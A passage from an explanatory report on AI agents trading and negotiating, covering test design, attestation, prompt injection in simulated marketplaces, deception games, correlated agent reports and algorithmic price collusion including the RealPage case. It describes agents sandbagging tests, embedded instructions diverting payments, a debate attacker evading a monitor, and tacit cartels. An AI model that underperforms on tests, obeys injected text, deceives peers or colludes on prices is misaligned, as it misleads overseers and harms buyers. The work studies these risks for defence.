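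One example is *sandbagging*, in which an agent deliberately underperforms on a test. A tester evaluates an agent and then decides which actions to permit, without knowing the agent's ability or its bias (a number like the supplier's *b*). The test's value depends on how ability and bias are correlated. If more able agents are less biased, the tester can do as well as if it knew both from the start, by offering more freedom to agents that pass harder tests. Able agents want that freedom, and the more biased agents can't pass. If more able agents are more biased, the tester would like to restrict those that pass, but they would then fail on purpose. The best it can do is offer every agent the same permissions, which it could have done without a test.

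A pass shows the purchasing agent that a supplier has the ability, but a failure shows inability only if the supplier wanted to pass. Suppliers have a reason to try if the test leads to bigger orders, but not if it leads only to closer inspection.

In an open system, though, a supplier's agent could forward the buyer's test to a stronger model, pass, and then do the job with a cheaper one. The test would show only that the supplier had access to the tested ability that day. To rule this out, the buyer has to keep testing during the job or get evidence of which model is doing the work.

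### What an attestation covers

An *attestation* is a signed statement, by a third party or a device, that some fact about an agent or its work is true. People can easily read too much into one. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, doesn't make the file's contents true, a signature doesn't show that the signer had authority, and a record lodged with an outsider doesn't show that nothing is missing. For example, a device might attest that unaltered software tested 20 sensors and passed them all, but that doesn't help if the firm is worried that the other 1,980 come from a different batch.

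*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) formalizes this for a dispute about price. The selling agent's owner instructs it to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, so it asks for (1 − η) times its own estimate of that value. The buying agent's owner demands a share σ, so the buying agent pays at most (1 − σ) times its own estimate.

Suppose both shares are 20%. If the supplier's agent thinks a sensor is worth $13 to the firm, it asks for $10.40. If the firm's agent thinks the sensor is worth $12, it pays at most $9.60. The sensor costs $9 to make, so a profitable deal exists, but the agents don't reach it even though their owners chose the same rule.

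Evidence about the supplier's estimate might help. If it persuaded the firm's agent that a sensor is worth $13, the two would agree on $10.40. An attestation that the supplier's software followed its pricing rule wouldn't help, because nobody disputes that. In another deal, the firm might suspect that the supplier had added a surcharge after noticing the firm's deadline. Then it would need proof that the software followed the rule, and evidence about the estimate wouldn't help. If the two agreed on the value but the firm insisted on 30% while the supplier offered 20%, no attestation would produce a deal.

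Some claims need evidence about three things: what the owner authorised, which data the agent used and whether the stated program produced the offer. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of the three, so evidence that covers 90% of each covers only 73% of the whole claim. Sellers may provide less evidence than would be best overall, since they pay for it while buyers save on inspections. They may instead provide too much if it helps them charge more. The model predicts that better evidence would lead owners to give their agents more freedom to negotiate, a prediction worth testing in a real market.

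### Bargaining between unequal agents

Each side in a negotiation knows things it would lose money by revealing. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer's agent knew its budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers compared mismatched pairs with a baseline in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, played both sides. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline. Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5, the worst of them, received 14% less. These are averages in dollars over the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so the most expensive items dominate them.

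Some of the losses came from buyers' agents revealing their budgets. Their instructions told them not to do this unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. If the budget was above the list price, sellers sometimes raised their offer towards it, and some buyers accepted. To prevent such leaks, the owner could give the agent only a target price and keep the real limit in separate software that approves payments. That software would also stop agents from overspending. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, overspent most often, in about 12% of cases.

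In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without further human input. In the version whose deals were carried out with real goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

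The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The participants were colleagues trading household items, so the experiment may understate how much a stronger agent could gain at a stranger's expense.

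A bigger model isn't always a better negotiator. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that negotiation improved steadily with model size within one family of models, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link across the models it tested. Owners would do better to test an agent on the kind of deal it will make than to judge it by size.

Agents also take longer than necessary to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information bargained over supply contracts and reached agreement 98.9% of the time. They took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. The agents' deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains before losses from delay and 66.2% after them, compared with 96.4% after delay for ideally rational negotiators.

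### Lies and embedded instructions

Games with hidden adversaries test whether agents can tell when another agent is lying. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. Each day, all the players debate and vote on whom to exile. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, with 20 undecided.

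About 72% of the statements that players flagged as deceptive were deceptive according to the speaker. That is only slightly better than flagging at random, because speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive. The players caught 48% of the deceptive statements. The labels are also doubtful, since ordinary villagers, who have little to hide, labelled 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive. The paper also gives conflicting counts of statements, with 7,320 in its summary and 324 in its results. Its results give no reason to rely on an agent's judgement that a counterparty is lying, but they are too unreliable to show how poor that judgement is.

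Agents in markets are also exposed to *prompt injection*, an attack in which a stranger's message contains instructions. A language model reads its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text, so it may treat part of the message as an order. The theory of cheap talk doesn't cover this attack. It assumes that a receiver can always ignore a message and that a message can change only what the receiver believes, whereas an embedded instruction can change what the receiver is trying to do.

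*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both persuasion and injection in a simulated market that Microsoft built. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. When the search returned the three best matches, the better models came close to the best possible deals, so ordinary conversation can work well between agents with different owners. The researchers then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented satisfied customers or spread fear about competitors. Others embedded instructions, in a mild and a strong version.

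Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several tactics, and injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented customers also won extra payments from the small models. (Whether many agents repeating a claim should make it more believable is a separate question.)

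These tests used 2025 models and a fixed set of texts. Newer models may resist those texts better, but a real attacker could keep rewriting the text until it worked. A model that resists obvious tricks may also still be fooled by plausible lies. Yang and colleagues' buyers nearly always preferred listings with invented features, even though those listings contained no embedded instructions.

All the models also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much by answering first as it could expect to gain by making a better offer late. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

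*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes a marketplace in which persuasive text can do less damage. If one model reads the suppliers' proposals, picks the winner, judges the work and sets the payment, a single manipulative proposal can influence all four steps, so the paper proposes separating them. Unsupported claims would stay visible to people but wouldn't count as evidence, and each supplier's payment would depend on something outside its own report, such as a hidden test or a later audit.

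A language model might still have to sort the claims from the evidence, and the text could mislead it while it does so. Ordinary software can avoid some of these problems. For example, the firm could have a program collect offers until a deadline and show them to the purchasing agent together, in random order, so that a supplier would gain nothing by answering first.

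## When agreement among agents is evidence

A purchasing agent that doubts a supplier's answers can ask other agents. Suppose the firm has to pay in advance and wants to know whether the supplier is about to go bankrupt. Three analyst agents with different owners predict that it will. One has examined the supplier's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed the companies that sell to it. Suppose instead that all three got their prediction from the same credit report, though each gives its own detailed argument. The firm may then learn little more from the three agents than it could have from one.

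This contrast comes from *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), which defines a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the truth (whether the supplier will fail), *R* the reports the firm already holds and *Z* a new report. *Z* is an *epistemic Sybil* if

I(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side is the average amount by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has *R*. When it is zero, a firm that reasons correctly assigns the same probability to bankruptcy whether or not it reads *Z*.

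Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when their reports draw on different sources, regardless of who sent them. Forty agents with forty verified owners can all repeat one credit report, and the identity checks that stop ordinary Sybil attacks don't prevent this. Agents often do this in good faith, passing on what they read. Two agents with the same owner can each add something if they looked at different evidence. The same problem affects anything that pools reports, including a reputation score.

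A second report based on the same source can still be useful, for example if the first agent missed a footnote. But agents that rely only on the credit report can't together reveal more about the supplier than the credit report contains.

### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Suppose bankruptcy and survival are equally likely beforehand, and two agents, each right 70% of the time, both predict bankruptcy. If the second agent copied the first, the probability of bankruptcy is 0.70. If their errors are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845. The firm sees the same two messages in both cases, so a rule that uses only the messages must give the same probability in both, and it will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them. Bara proves that some error is unavoidable for any accuracy between 50% and 100%, even if the rule chooses its answer at random.

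A firm that knew how common copying was could be right on average. If half of all such pairs were copies, the correct estimate would be about 0.753. This is closer to 0.70 than to 0.845 because copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time, so agreement is a sign of copying. But in an open system, an attacker can make copying more common whenever that helps the attacker.

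### What the hundredth agent adds

Most reports fall somewhere between a pure copy and independent evidence. Suppose several agents estimate a number from one document. The document contains an error with variance σ², and each agent adds a separate reading error with variance ν². Averaging *m* estimates reduces the reading error to ν²/*m* but leaves the document's error untouched. The *m* estimates are therefore worth

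*m*/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, in this case σ²/(σ² + ν²). As *m* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 2 agents | 10 agents | 32 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.719 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

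The formula is exact if errors follow a bell curve and every pair of agents has the same correlation. Yes-or-no reports can be worth less than the formula gives. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The agents read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave the first segment's revenue directly, the second's as a percentage of the first's, and the third's as growth over an earlier figure. The agent had to work out the total. The memo's figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. A program then combined the agents' estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the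 time.

When the program treated all the estimates as independent, its ranges became far too narrow, and its coverage (the share of ranges that contained the truth) fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32 reports from the same memo. The drop came from the shared memo rather than the number of reports. With 16 reports, coverage was 0.400 when they all came from one memo and 0.927 when each came from its own.

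Telling the program which reports shared a memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. The ranges were still somewhat too narrow because the agents, all running on one model, tended to misread a memo in the same way. Their reading errors had a correlation of 0.719, so 32 readings of a memo gave about as much information as 1.4 independent readings. As evidence about the company's true revenue, they were equivalent to only about 1.2 reports, because all 32 also contained the memo's own error. Correcting for both the shared memos and the shared misreadings brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara added the second correction after seeing that the first was not enough, but estimated it from a separate set of companies. The 0.719 correlation comes from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic and will differ for other tasks.

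### Different models, similar mistakes

Agreement among agents from different AI companies is weaker evidence than one might expect, because their models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

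Models from the same family were only slightly more alike in their errors than models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. These panels don't show how newer models would do, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. (A shared model can also make separately owned agents act alike in a market, which is easy to mistake for collusion.)

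### Spotting copies by their wording

Removing reports that resemble each other can fail as a defence, because reports from one source may be worded differently. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four. Bara replaced the explanations with template text in similar or contrasting styles and left the estimates unchanged. Contrasting styles increased the number of groups by 1.425 on average, while using four memos instead of one increased it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. The program grouped reports by wording instead of origin, and no similarity threshold fixed this. The test was harsh because Bara deliberately broke any link between a report's style and its source.

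*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a text-matching program on real news articles. The program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the originals, but in tests of 200 articles with each of three language models, it linked none of the copies the models had reworded. A second method, which checked whether a later report named people or places missing from the earlier one, worked much better on reworded copies but recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source. Invented details can also fool this check. With both methods running, the small model phi4 accepted 14% of false claims spread through reworded copies, and 34% when the copies included invented details.

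Without filters, small models treat copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, first in one news report and then in three identical reports from different outlets. Acceptance rose from 6% to 71% in Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried one outlet's name, so an attacker does better by attributing the copies to different outlets. A note saying the reports were reprints of one story barely affected these two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims after reading the note, but it accepted 36% when the reports were worded differently and the note called them rewrites of one story.

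Newer models can do the calculation almost perfectly if they have the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models six yes-or-no reports from two sources, along with the exact accuracy and correlation of the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. When the prompt described the dependence between reports only in words, Opus came that close in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Part of this drop was unavoidable, since the words didn't contain enough information to work out the exact answer. A purchasing agent in an open market would rarely have even a reliable description of how the reports it receives depend on each other.

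The popular instruction to "count each source once" can also make answers worse. When three reports shared a source label but erred independently, the two strong models followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, so their previously near-perfect answers got worse. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave agreeing reports too much weight, the instruction helped when the reports were strongly dependent and hurt when they were weakly dependent.

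### Agents that influence each other

Agents can start with separate evidence and lose their independence by watching one another. Suppose agents decide in turn whether to trust a supplier, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If the first two trust the supplier, a third agent with an unfavourable clue weighs it against two favourable ones and trusts the supplier too. It would have done the same with a favourable clue, so later agents learn nothing from its choice. The hundredth agent's choice is based on the same two clues as the third's. Economists described these *information cascades* in 1992.

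Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for similar behaviour in 168,480 agents running on 13 models. The agents took turns recommending unfamiliar songs from their titles and lyrics, and some could see how many recommendations each song already had. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently, and this held for all 13 models. More capable models herded less. In an earlier experiment with people, songs' popularity moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16 groups. This happened much less consistently among the agents, though the experiments differed in several ways, so the comparison is loose. Because song recommendations have no correct answer, the study also could not measure how much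 herding reduced accuracy.

Other experiments use questions that have correct answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another, even though some of these groups were just arbitrary colours. Asking models to reason step by step halved the 13.3% rate to 6.7%. Coordinated agents could therefore gain influence by claiming to run on the same model as their target, but most models in this experiment usually didn't switch to the wrong answer.

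A single skilled persuader can do far more damage. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three agents debated exam questions with a fourth that secretly argued for a wrong answer. The attacker trained a model to imitate the other agents, using records of about 3,000 debates. It then practised on this model and used it to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. The three honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, even though the attacker ran on a smaller model than theirs. The attacker offered plausible but false derivations and sometimes claimed that the group had already agreed. A monitoring model identified it in only 13% of debates.

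Defences that filtered messages raised accuracy to 32–46%. Training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attacker restored accuracy to 69%, and this also worked against an older attack. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against the improved agents, so the defence may be weaker against an attacker that adapts. Persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy even without an attacker. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, the most stubborn of three agents was among the least accurate, but its reasoning led another agent to change its verdict 324 times.

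A buyer can limit how much agents influence each other by collecting all their answers before sharing any of them. That works when the buyer runs the discussion, but it can't rule out that agents with different owners talked beforehand.

### What provenance records can certify

The buyer can't tell from the reports alone where their information came from, so it needs a *provenance record*, which lists the sources and earlier reports behind each one. A trustworthy record can show that two agents used the same credit report, or that a third only summarised the first two. But it doesn't show how strongly the reports' errors are correlated, which the buyer needs to know to weigh the reports.

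A record of the documents agents used also cannot prove that their reports are independent. Two agents may cite different documents that both rely on a source neither document mentions. An agent told only to summarise a report may also add something its model learned in training, so even a complete list of documents can omit a source. The original sources may also be false. If the record prevents an attacker from presenting one document as many, the attacker can write many documents instead. Unless somebody checks who produced them, this is the ordinary Sybil problem, in which one party poses as several.

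Owners also have reasons to misstate where their reports came from. Suppose the firm will order only if the probability that the supplier is sound is at least 0.8, and the supplier presents two favourable reports that are each right 70% of the time. With the same even odds as before, the firm would put the probability at 0.845 if it believed the reports were independent, but at only 0.70 if it knew that one copied the other. The supplier therefore wins the order only if it hides the copying. An owner who sells reports has a similar motive if buyers pay more for independent evidence. Paying reviewers for agreement doesn't solve this, since copying is an easy way to agree. Bara leaves open how to design a mechanism in which nobody gains by misstating their sources.

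Some owners have legitimate reasons to keep their sources secret. A bank may not want to reveal whose payment data it holds, and a journalist may need to protect an informant. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could show that two lists of sources don't overlap without revealing their contents. Such a proof would cover only the sources the owners had listed.

The firm can rely less on owners' declarations by choosing the sources itself. It could give one agent the supplier's accounts and another the bank data, or send a laboratory some sensors picked at random from the delivery. It would then know what each report was based on. But two agents running on the same model might still misread their separate documents in the same way.

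## What collusion is and when it can last

Agents that run on the same model may also quote the same price. Suppose the firm asks two suppliers to price an order of 2,000 sensors, and both suppliers' agents quote $11.40 per sensor. The suppliers may have agreed to keep prices high, or their agents may have worked out the same figure from the same market data. The firm can report a price-fixing deal to the authorities, but if there was no deal, it can only look for a cheaper supplier.

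*Collusion* is coordination among agents that benefits them or their owners at the expense of those the rules of the setting protect. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use a similar definition from economics in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. They call collusion *explicit* when the parties communicate or sign an agreement, and *tacit* when they only watch and match each other's moves. An agent can collude in this sense without wanting to harm anyone. Reid and colleagues likewise use the word for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, whatever the agents intend.

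Coordination that doesn't hurt the protected group is ordinary cooperation. If suppliers agree on a standard plug, for example, buyers gain because they can switch suppliers more easily. Similar behaviour without coordination is *parallel conduct*. For example, each supplier might raise its prices the day after silicon becomes more expensive, regardless of what the others do. Agents that share a model can also reach similar prices without coordinating, because they reason alike from similar data.

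Observers often can't tell parallel conduct from tacit collusion by prices alone. A competing supplier cuts its price whenever that would earn it more this month, while a colluding one gives up that profit because it expects retaliation. Someone with access to the agents could test for this in a simulated market by telling one agent that competitors can't see its quotes. A competing agent has no reason to change its price, but a colluding one can now undercut the others without provoking retaliation. Language models are sensitive to wording, so the test would need many versions of the prompt.

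### Borderline cases

The two $11.40 quotes are parallel conduct if each agent calculated its price without considering how the other would respond. But suppliers can also coordinate through a shared model, without contact or threats. An owner might choose a model because a competitor uses it and it tends to price high. Or an agent might reason that the other supplier's agent runs on the same model and will think the same way, so if one quotes $12, the other will too. The test with hidden quotes would probably miss this kind of coordination.

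Suppose two agents review each other's code for a client, and each approves the other's work without reading it. They are colluding against the client if each does so because the other returns the favour, but they are only careless if each would approve anyone's work. The client could find out which by adding a strict reviewer and checking whether an agent starts rejecting the reviewer's code after the reviewer rejects its code. The reviews are worthless either way, so the client should spot-check approvals before it knows the cause.

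Buyers' agents that pool their orders to get a bulk discount are cooperating, as long as the sellers know they are dealing with a group and can refuse. The same agents are colluding if they enter an auction that requires independent bids and agree that only one of them will bid seriously. That agreement breaks a rule that protects the seller, while pooling orders only makes the seller negotiate with a large customer, which no rule forbids.

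An owner with ten storefronts can set one price for all of them without colluding with anyone, and competition law generally treats companies under common control as one firm. But if a marketplace promises buyers independent quotes and the owner hides the common ownership, the ten storefronts' agents are coordinating at the expense of the buyers that promise protects. This meets the definition of collusion, although a competition authority would have no agreement between separate firms to prosecute. It is also a Sybil attack, so the marketplace needs evidence of who owns the storefronts.

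### When a cartel can hold

A *cartel* is a group of sellers that collude, usually to keep prices up. The prospect of future business can keep a supplier honest, but it can also keep the supplier in a cartel.

Suppose *n* suppliers can each make a good sensor for $9, and any of them could fill the firm's monthly order of 2,000 alone. The firm will pay up to $12 and picks at random among equal quotes. If the suppliers compete, the price falls to about $9 and nobody makes a profit. If they all quote $12, they earn $6,000 a month between them, or 6,000/*n* each on average. A supplier that quotes $11.99 instead wins the whole order and earns almost $6,000, but the others then cut their prices to $9 for good. With the discount factor δ, staying in the cartel pays at least as well as cheating when

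(6,000/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 6,000, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For two suppliers the threshold is 0.5, and for ten it is 0.9. If δ is 0.8, two suppliers can sustain the cartel but ten can't, because each of the ten would give up $2,400 in future profit to gain an extra $5,400 now.

If two owners have five storefronts each, the threshold is 0.5. Each owner receives half the cartel's profit, so undercutting can at most double its income, whereas one of ten separate suppliers could multiply its income by ten. A buyer who counted storefronts instead of owners would greatly underestimate the risk of collusion.

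The formula assumes a permanent price war. If the suppliers return to $12 after three months, the threshold for two suppliers rises only slightly, to 0.54. Ten suppliers would need a price war of at least ten months, however patient they are, because a supplier that cheats once gains nine months' worth of its cartel income.

#### How soon the others notice

A supplier that offers secret discounts can cheat for longer. If the others take *k* months to respond, the cheating supplier wins *k* orders instead of one, and the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

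| | Others respond after one month | Others respond after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Three suppliers | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Ten suppliers | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ten storefronts, two equal owners | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Secret discounts are also harder to detect in a larger group. In a cartel of two, an honest supplier loses five orders in a row by chance only about 3% of the time, so a losing streak is suspicious. In a cartel of ten, this happens 59% of the time. The suppliers could compare their records, but those conversations would be evidence against them.

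This is why authorities often recommend sealed bids. Idowu and colleagues explain that in an open auction, bidders can signal to each other and punish a defector immediately, while sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without being detected right away. They also describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding future price increases because the companies were using the announcements as signals.

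Software that checks competitors' prices all day, however, can help a cartel last. Suppose a dollar of profit next year is worth 90 cents today and orders arrive steadily. If suppliers could respond to a price cut only once a year, a cartel of up to ten could hold. If they respond the next day, a cheat gains only one day's orders, and a cartel of up to about 3,460 could hold. Price monitoring helps much less when orders are rare and large, because a cheat can win a whole year's business with one quote.

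A cartel of 3,460 strangers is unlikely. The condition means only that no supplier would gain by leaving a cartel that already exists. When it holds, suppliers could also sustain a price of $10 or $11, or compete, so they still have to settle on one price. They can do that by talking, following a leader, or perhaps all consulting the same model.

#### New sellers

A new supplier with the same costs can quote $11.99 and take the order. The cartel must then let the newcomer in or start a price war. Adding a third member to a cartel of two raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, and each further member raises it again. Idowu and colleagues give an example from the French mobile phone market. Orange, SFR and Bouygues had all avoided offering low-cost plans, but they launched cheap brands to defend their share when Free Mobile entered in 2012.

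Defences against whitewashing can also protect cartels. Registering a new supplier agent costs almost nothing, which should make cartels fragile in an open system, but entry becomes slower and more expensive when buyers distrust new names or demand deposits from them.

Verified ownership has a similar side effect, because it can help a cartel catch members who cheat. Without it, a member could secretly undercut its partners by opening a storefront under a new name, and they would assume it belonged to an outsider. If the partners can look up the storefront's owner, they know whom to punish. A marketplace could show ownership links only to buyers, although a seller could pose as a buyer to see them.

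### More agents, or more varied ones

More agents make collusion harder only if they have different owners who set prices separately. Even counting owners can be misleading, because a supplier that receives a share *s* of the cartel's profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep colluding. If one owner runs nine storefronts, another runs one, and every storefront gets an equal share, the small owner needs a discount factor of at least 0.9. The large owner can lower this to 0.5 by giving the small owner half the business, which might be worth it to avoid a price war.

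A shared pricing service can cancel the benefit of having many owners. If ten suppliers let one service set their prices and rarely override it, there is effectively one decision-maker, and hardly any supplier is left to undercut the others.

Differences in cost make collusion harder. Suppose two suppliers have costs of $9 and $10 and split the business equally at a price of $12. The lower-cost supplier averages $3,000 a month in the cartel, but it would still earn about $2,000 a month in a price war by quoting just under $10. Because it would lose less in a price war, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The suppliers can lower it to 0.6 by giving the lower-cost one 60% of the business, but it is hard to settle on that split without communicating.

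Using different models probably helps less. Two models may misread each other's signals, which makes tacit collusion harder to start, but owners with the same costs face the same incentives whichever models they use. An owner can also replace an agent that keeps starting price wars. Kohli found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they may also settle on similar prices. A buyer that wants competitive quotes would do better to look for suppliers with different owners, costs and pricing tools.

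### What competition law requires

Economists can call an outcome collusive even when no one has agreed to anything, but US law generally requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and California's Cartwright Act both ban agreements that restrain trade, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. To bring a conspiracy claim in federal court, a plaintiff generally has to allege facts that rule out independent action, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025).

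EU law can require less. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers both agreements and *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching a full agreement. The leading case on software involved Lithuanian travel agencies that used a booking system called Eturas. The system's operator sent them a message announcing a limit on their discounts. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew about the message could be liable. According to an analysis on Mondaq, they could protect themselves by publicly distancing themselves from the limit or reporting it.

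Both systems let a firm watch its competitors' public prices and adjust its own, which leaves a gap when software colludes though nobody told it to. If suppliers tell their agents only to maximise profit, and the agents message each other and settle on $12, investigators at least have a record of contact. A court might hold the owners responsible, as it can when employees fix prices without permission. According to Perkins Coie, guidance that Britain's competition authority published in March 2026 takes this approach in consumer law, making businesses answerable for their AI agents as they are for employees.

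If the agents never communicate, and each has learned that a price cut starts a price war, they are colluding under the definition above. But a US plaintiff would struggle to show an agreement, and a concerted practice normally requires some direct or indirect contact between firms. Idowu and colleagues add that investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people's decisions, but can hardly tell which part of an agent's training led it to charge a high price.

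### The RealPage case

The best-known case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. US prosecutors say people designed the software to coordinate prices. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement. In the first, landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, which RealPage's software used to recommend prices to their competitors. In the second, they agreed to align their pricing by adopting software they knew would do this. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, so on this theory competitors could form an agreement without contacting each other directly. The complaint alleges, however,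 that some landlords discussed pricing strategies with each other at RealPage's user meetings. The software also had "guardrails" that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents.

Landlords didn't have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025), which makes the arrangement less like a cartel that fixes one price. But competitors can still reduce competition if they usually accept advice based on each other's confidential information.

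RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to override a recommendation, and each must set its own rules for accepting recommendations automatically.

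One term of the settlement also addresses similar prices that come from a shared model. When a building has too little rental history, RealPage estimates demand from another building's data or from a "synthetic curve", which it draws without transaction or nonpublic data. The settlement bars competing buildings with different owners from using the same substitute data or curve. The department evidently thought that a shared assumption about demand could align prices even when it revealed no confidential information. The settlement still allows competing landlords to use the same software.

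Renters brought their own class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. The court has approved settlements (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website). Several states are still suing and reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled a March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

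The settlements therefore provide little guidance on how a court would rule in a similar case. Davis Polk notes that US judges also disagree about the legal test. Some treat such arrangements as automatically illegal, while others apply the *rule of reason*, under which a court weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. In the cases so far, it has mattered whether the algorithm used competitors' information.

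### New state laws

Four US states have passed laws on pricing algorithms that competitors share:

| State | In force from | Markets | What the law bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2025 | Housing | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents on advice from software that combines several owners' data |
| California | January 2026 | All | Using a common pricing algorithm in a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices |
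| Connecticut | January 2026 | Housing | Setting rents with software that processes competitors' nonpublic data |
| New Jersey | July 2027 | Housing | Pooling owners' nonpublic data to set rents, and tacit or express agreements on rents |

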